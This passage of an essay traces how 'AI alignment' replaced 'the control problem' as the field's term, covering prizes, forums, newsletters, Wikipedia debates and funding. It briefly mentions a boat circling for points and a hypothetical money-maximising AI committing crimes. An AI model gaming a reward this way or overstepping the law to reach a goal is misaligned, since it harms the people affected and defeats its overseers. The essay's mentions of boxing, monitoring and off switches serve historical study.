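Few people defended the old name at length while it was going out of use. Christiano came closest in 2018, when he called Arbital's broad idea of alignment "a much less useful concept than Nick's control problem". But he was defending Nick Bostrom's concept and had already given up the word. There are three arguments for the word itself.

In engineering, "control" is a neutral term that does not imply that the thing being controlled is hostile. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room. Engineers also use the word for keeping a rocket on course, so Yudkowsky's picture of pointing a rocket could illustrate a control problem as easily as an alignment problem. Bostrom used the word similarly in the summary of his book, where he asked how people could "engineer initial conditions" so that they would survive an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in machine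 intelligence. He called this a "controlled detonation", which people control by preparing it properly, since they cannot do much once it has started.

The engineering sense of "control" has limits, because a boiler has no model of its thermostat and cannot plan around it, while a superintelligence might understand its operators very well. People who hear something adversarial in "control" may be responding to this difference. Bostrom also thought the difference was what made the problem hard, and a completely neutral word would hide it.

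Another advantage of "control" is that it raises the question of who decides, because somebody has to do the controlling. Arbital's definition of alignment requires only good outcomes, and an AI could in principle meet it by ruling well without consulting anyone. Writers still used "control" for the idea that people should keep the final say, as in the Asilomar principle of "Human Control" and the subtitle of Russell's 2019 book. A commenter on *Don’t Call It AI Alignment* recommended the 2020 paper by Critch and Krueger, which divides the delegation of tasks to AI into instruction, comprehension and control. Critch and Krueger evidently thought that an AI could receive and understand its instructions and still leave people without control of it.

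This argument depends more on the everyday meaning of the word than on Bostrom's. He wanted to control what a superintelligence would do, and one way to do that was to give it good values at the start and let it act on them, with nobody in charge afterwards. "Control" also leaves open which people should have it.

The last argument is the strongest. The term "the control problem" applies whether or not anyone succeeds in giving an AI the right goals. If an attempt to align an AI fails, people still have a control problem, and they may need the box, the monitoring and the off switch. Broad definitions of alignment also cover this case, as does the compromise that Christiano reported. But the word "alignment" alone is less likely to bring it to mind, because it names the result everyone hopes for.

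## How far "alignment" had replaced "control" by the end of 2019

By the end of 2019, specialists had put "alignment" in the names of their main forum, a newsletter, a podcast and a prize. Others were slower to change. Wikipedia's article was still called "AI control problem", and Russell had just published a book with "the Problem of Control" in its subtitle.

### Who adopted "alignment", and when

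These are the main dated uses outside Russell's work, MIRI's research agendas and the laboratories' papers:

- March 2015: MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for technical discussion. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) quotes a welcome post that gives the subject as "the difficulties of value alignment".
- August 2017: Christiano (2017), in *Funding for alignment research*, offered about $120,000 for independent work on "AI alignment".
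- November 2017: Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev announced the AI Alignment Prize.
- April 2018: Rohin Shah sent out the first Alignment Newsletter on the 9th. At about the same time, Bensinger quoted a definition of "AI alignment" from the Open Philanthropy Project.
- July 2018: the team behind LessWrong opened a test version of the Alignment Forum on the 10th. The full site followed on 29 October.
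- 2018: the Future of Life Institute's AI Alignment Podcast began, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

A project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Grant Program* also uses the phrase "AI alignment problem", for the question of how future AI systems could be "reliably aligned with human interests". MIRI probably wrote the summary, because the wording is so close to the title of its 2014 agenda. The competition itself used a different label. Its aim was to make AI "robust and beneficial", according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017).

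Christiano's offer confirms that he was using the new name by August 2017. At the $10,000 a month he was willing to pay, the whole sum would have supported one person for a year.

#### The prize

Christiano also paid for the AI Alignment Prize and made the final decisions. In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) asked for new ideas about how to give "future smarter than human intelligence" goals that match humanity's. They welcomed philosophy and research on related social, economic or political issues, but not work on the dangers of existing machine learning systems, unless it was relevant to smarter-than-human AI. The prize therefore used "alignment" for a problem that began at almost the same level of intelligence as Bostrom's control problem.

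Some entrants still used the older term "friendly AI". One called his entry "Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration", and another had the phrase in the address of his blog post. A commenter reported seeing the alignment prize announced on "the control problem reddit", a forum named after Bostrom's term.

The organisers had promised $5,000 but paid $15,000 in the first round. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives a total of $50,000 for the four rounds, though its figures for the separate rounds add up to $60,000. Entries fell from 40 to 37, then to 12 and 10. The organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the time the contest took to run, and nothing suggests that entrants had a problem with the name.

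#### The newsletter

Shah's newsletter grew out of weekly emails he wrote for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Shah (2019) recalled in *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective* that he sent the first issue to himself and one test recipient. A year later the newsletter had 889 subscribers and two more writers.

CHAI still used the word "safety" when writing about the Alignment Newsletter. Its *Rohin Shah Publishes One Year Retrospective on the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) describes the newsletter as a summary of recent papers "related to AI safety".

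#### Open Philanthropy's definition

The version that Bensinger quoted in 2018 called for AI systems that "reliably do what their users want them to do". A later page by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) refers to systems that "robustly try to do what their designers intended". The page mentions Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, both founded in 2021, so this wording dates from that year or later.

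An AI that tries to help and makes a terrible mistake fails the first definition but can satisfy the second, which is closer to Christiano's. The second also refers to designers instead of users. A shopping assistant designed to steer customers towards expensive products may do what its designers intended but not what its users want.

Both versions still refer to systems "much more capable" than people. Like the prize's organisers, Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in the future machines that had worried Bostrom.

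#### The forum

The Alignment Forum replaced the site that MIRI had opened in 2015. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* explained that the old site was difficult to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. The developers also wanted the new site to cover more than "agent foundations", MIRI's name for its mathematical work on ideal agents, because people following other approaches to alignment needed somewhere to talk to each other.

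The site's developers asked the people they had invited to the test version what they wanted to read, and 34 replied. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated theoretical research of the kind done at MIRI and CHAI 4.4 on average, and machine learning research of the kind done at OpenAI and DeepMind 4.2. "Alignment" was a convenient title for a site whose readers wanted both, because neither group of researchers had to adopt the other's name for its work.

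When the full site opened, Habryka (2018) described it in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* as a "hub for technical AI alignment research and discussion". New posts and comments appeared automatically on LessWrong, where anyone could reply. The forum had few members, but their posts brought its name to a much larger readership.

Few of these adoptions replaced "control". The forum's new name replaced "agent foundations", while the prize, podcast and newsletter were new. Christiano's blog is the clearest case of someone replacing "control" with "alignment" in a title. The list is better evidence that "alignment" had become the normal choice for new projects than that people had abandoned "the control problem".

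### Where "control" survived

MIRI's own circle was still using "control" in 2015. In *New forum for MIRI research*, the LessWrong announcement of the 2015 site, one of the organisers recommended a summary of work on "corrigibility, utility indifference, and related control ideas". Utility indifference means designing a machine to have no preference about whether people switch it off. In the comments, people at MIRI and their critics wrote about "FAI" and "AI safety". The welcome post may have said "value alignment", but its readers did not immediately adopt the term.

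Reddit's ControlProblem forum still had its old name in November 2017, when the prize appeared there, so its readers could evidently take an interest in "alignment" without renaming the forum.

#### Wikipedia's change of title

Wikipedia's *Talk:AI alignment*, where editors discussed what to call the article, is the best record of how the general reader's vocabulary changed. Editors renamed the article between 27 January 2021, when one of them, SoerenMind, was still planning to suggest a new title, and 1 June 2022, when SoerenMind wrote that it had moved from "AI Control Problem" to "AI Alignment".

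Earlier, on 7 April 2020, another editor had suggested renaming the article's section on "motivation control", which corresponds to Bostrom's motivation selection, to "alignment". According to davidad's later history of the term, Wikipedia's editors made that change the same month. So for a time, "alignment" was a section within an article about the control problem, roughly where Christiano had placed it in 2018.

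In August 2020 SoerenMind, an editor who had worked in four AI safety laboratories and belonged to a machine learning group at Oxford, proposed a separate article on AI alignment. SoerenMind reported that researchers no longer understood "AI control" to include alignment and saw the two as complementary, since an AI could be aligned without being controlled, or the reverse. The editor added that "control problem" survived in "some popular writing".

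The other editors were less certain that usage had settled. One replied that the peer-reviewed literature contained little on "AI alignment", although the term had been "firming up in the community in the last 3-4 years", which would mean since 2016 or 2017. Another wrote that good sources supported conflicting terms, so they would have to use their own judgement. The editors considered "AI safety", "AI alignment and control" and "Technical approaches to AI safety" as titles, and one suggested turning the old article on Friendly AI into the new one.

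The editor SoerenMind knew the laboratories but was also arguing for a change. SoerenMind's account is good evidence of how some researchers spoke in 2020 and weaker evidence about everyone else.

Wikipedia's delay in changing the article's title probably makes the old term seem to have lasted longer than it did. The site prefers published secondary sources, and much of the writing on alignment was in blog posts and papers without peer review. In February 2021 an editor complained that the article relied on too many such papers, and SoerenMind removed many of them. An encyclopaedia with these rules will tend to adopt a new name late, even if most specialists already use it. In June 2022, after the title had changed, SoerenMind wrote that much of the article still suited the old one.

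### Why nobody has a good count

No published count seems to compare "AI alignment" with "the control problem" in papers, books or searches and separate the different meanings of each. The closest is in *Alignment* (July 2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, which gives the number of "Google Research results" (presumably from Google Scholar) for the single word "alignment" in each five-year period from 1970 to 2024. It also gives figures for the common word "results", as a rough check on how much the collection had grown.

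| Period | "Alignment" | "Results" | "Alignment" per 100 "results" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | 1,080,000 | 856,000 | 126 |
| 2010–2014 | 1,220,000 | 760,000 | 161 |
| 2015–2019 | 1,200,000 | 1,260,000 | 95 |
| 2020–2024 | 967,000 | 1,800,000 | 54 |

These figures are almost useless as evidence about AI, because "alignment" is also used in many other fields. Biologists align DNA sequences, engineers align lenses and shafts, and researchers in machine translation align the words of a sentence with those of its translation. A few thousand papers about AI would make little difference to a million results. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the word's frequency falling by about two thirds between 2010–2014 and 2020–2024, just as AI researchers were adopting it. Google's totals are also evidently rough estimates, since the count for "results" fell between the first two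 rows although researchers were publishing more.

A count of "control problem" would have a similar fault. In control engineering, a control problem is the task of finding inputs that make a system behave as required, such as the engine thrusts that put a satellite into the right orbit. Engineers were using the phrase long before Bostrom, and most of their uses have nothing to do with superintelligence.

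Searching for "AI alignment" and "AI control problem" would remove most of the unrelated results, but it would miss Russell's "value alignment", DeepMind's "agent alignment" and every use of "the control problem" without "AI" in front. A fair comparison would need a fixed collection of writing about AI risk, and someone to read each use and decide what the writer meant. Until somebody does this, the best measure available is the dates when groups adopted "alignment", though this over-represents groups that publish and name things.

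### Coordination or independent appeal

The spread of "alignment" has two main explanations. One is that a few dozen people who knew each other settled on the word, most clearly in the 2017 email thread, and then used it to name the things they ran. The other is that machine learning researchers found it useful for their own reasons and would have adopted it without any agreement.

The adoptions came soon after the thread, as they should have if coordination was responsible. Christiano's offer, the prize, the newsletter, OpenAI's paper on debate, the forum and DeepMind's paper on agent alignment all appeared in the 15 months or so from August 2017. If the word had simply appealed to machine learning researchers, they would have had no particular reason to wait until then. OpenAI had already described, in 2016, the boat that circled for points, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had listed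 faults the word could have described.

This evidence is only moderately strong because much of the field was growing at the same time. Someone naming a new newsletter or forum in 2018 might have picked the current term without knowing that anyone had agreed on it.

The wording is also evidence for coordination. People following an agreement should use the same phrase and mean something close to Bensinger's proposed meaning, the conflict between people and a very capable machine. The prize, Open Philanthropy and the forum all used "AI alignment", and the first two defined it by reference to machines more capable than people. Researchers who adopted the word because it suited their own systems should have used more varied phrases and included those systems in their definitions. The prize instead excluded the dangers of existing machine learning.

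DeepMind's paper fits the other explanation better. It used the term "agent alignment", did not limit the problem to systems above a certain level of intelligence, and included an example from machine translation. But its first author had worked with Christiano on the 2017 preference experiment, so he could easily have picked up the other group's vocabulary.

In 2015, MIRI's theorists were using the word "alignment" while keeping much of machine learning off their forum, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that machine learning created the demand for the word. The forum's welcome post used "value alignment" and, after an edit, discouraged posts about "general advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning". One commenter objected that this excluded useful work. He wrote that recommendation systems at Google and Facebook might be showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics,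 and that a system that respected its creators' values would help people immediately. A MIRI researcher replied that a small-scale experiment in learning values would be welcome, but that the performance of deep learning on standard tasks was a different subject.

The adopters also had close ties. Christiano paid for the prize, and MIRI helped build the forum that replaced its own. Shah worked at the centre run by Russell, who had made "value alignment" prominent. In October 2018 the forum's developers estimated that only 50 to 100 people worked in the field. Bensinger's email had gone to about a dozen people, roughly an eighth to a quarter of the field by that estimate, so it could have had a large effect.

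The thread cannot explain everything, though. Bensinger wrote to people who already used "AI alignment" often, so he was trying to settle the term's meaning as much as to promote it. Nobody seems to have published the list of recipients, and Shah, Habryka, Mowshowitz and Slepnev may not have been on it. They could have learned the term from MIRI's papers or from colleagues. Davidad thought nearly every current use of "AI alignment" goes back at least partly to MIRI, which would be true with or without the emails.

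Coordination explains the adoption of "alignment" in 2017 and 2018 better than the term's independent appeal does, if coordination includes copying colleagues and funders as well as explicit agreement. There would be good evidence of independent appeal if a machine learning group with no connection to MIRI, Russell or Christiano had started using the term by 2019, but none of the adopters described here was such a group.

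The appeal of the word "alignment" probably mattered more once it reached other researchers, and funding helped it reach them. In May 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1,245,000 over five years to support seven doctoral students in machine learning, chosen from more than 180 applicants. Its later list of suggested topics for such students is "centered around 'AI alignment'". Open Philanthropy says it looked for useful research by imagining that people build very powerful AI with the methods most common at the time, and considering how those methods might go wrong. For example, a system with the goal of maximising the money in a bank account might commit crimes to do so.

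A machine learning student could easily turn that into an experiment. But a student applying for the money also had a reason to learn the funder's vocabulary, so later adoptions of this kind are not entirely independent either.

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the main academic societies in AI, had announced a special track on "AI Alignment" for its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. According to the call for papers, which Language Log reproduced, the goals and actions of AI systems should be "aligned with human values".

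The AAAI-26 call treats control as part of alignment. Its topics include "scalable oversight and control" and how people can "control and monitor" systems that surpass human intelligence in some respects. Bostrom had done the reverse, treating the shaping of a machine's goals as part of the control problem, and in 2020 SoerenMind described alignment and control as separate and complementary.

They had also made "alignment" very broad. The track covers governance and the case in which "a malicious actor is intentionally attempting to misuse the system", though Bensinger had favoured the word partly to keep debates about bad actors out of the engineering. One reader of Language Log complained that the call was still too easy on people, and wrote that the "human deployers" of AI needed aligning, not the systems.

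"Control" is still a standard word for describing the danger itself. Carlsmith, for example, calls failure at the alignment problem a "loss of control". "AI control" is now also the name of a separate research area on ways to prevent an AI from doing serious harm even if its goals are wrong.

People who use the newer term, "alignment", also use the methods Bostrom called capability control. OpenAI's "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", from September 2026, lists alignment training beside containment and monitoring. In 2014, Bostrom would have classed the training as motivation selection and the containment as boxing, and called both work on the control problem.
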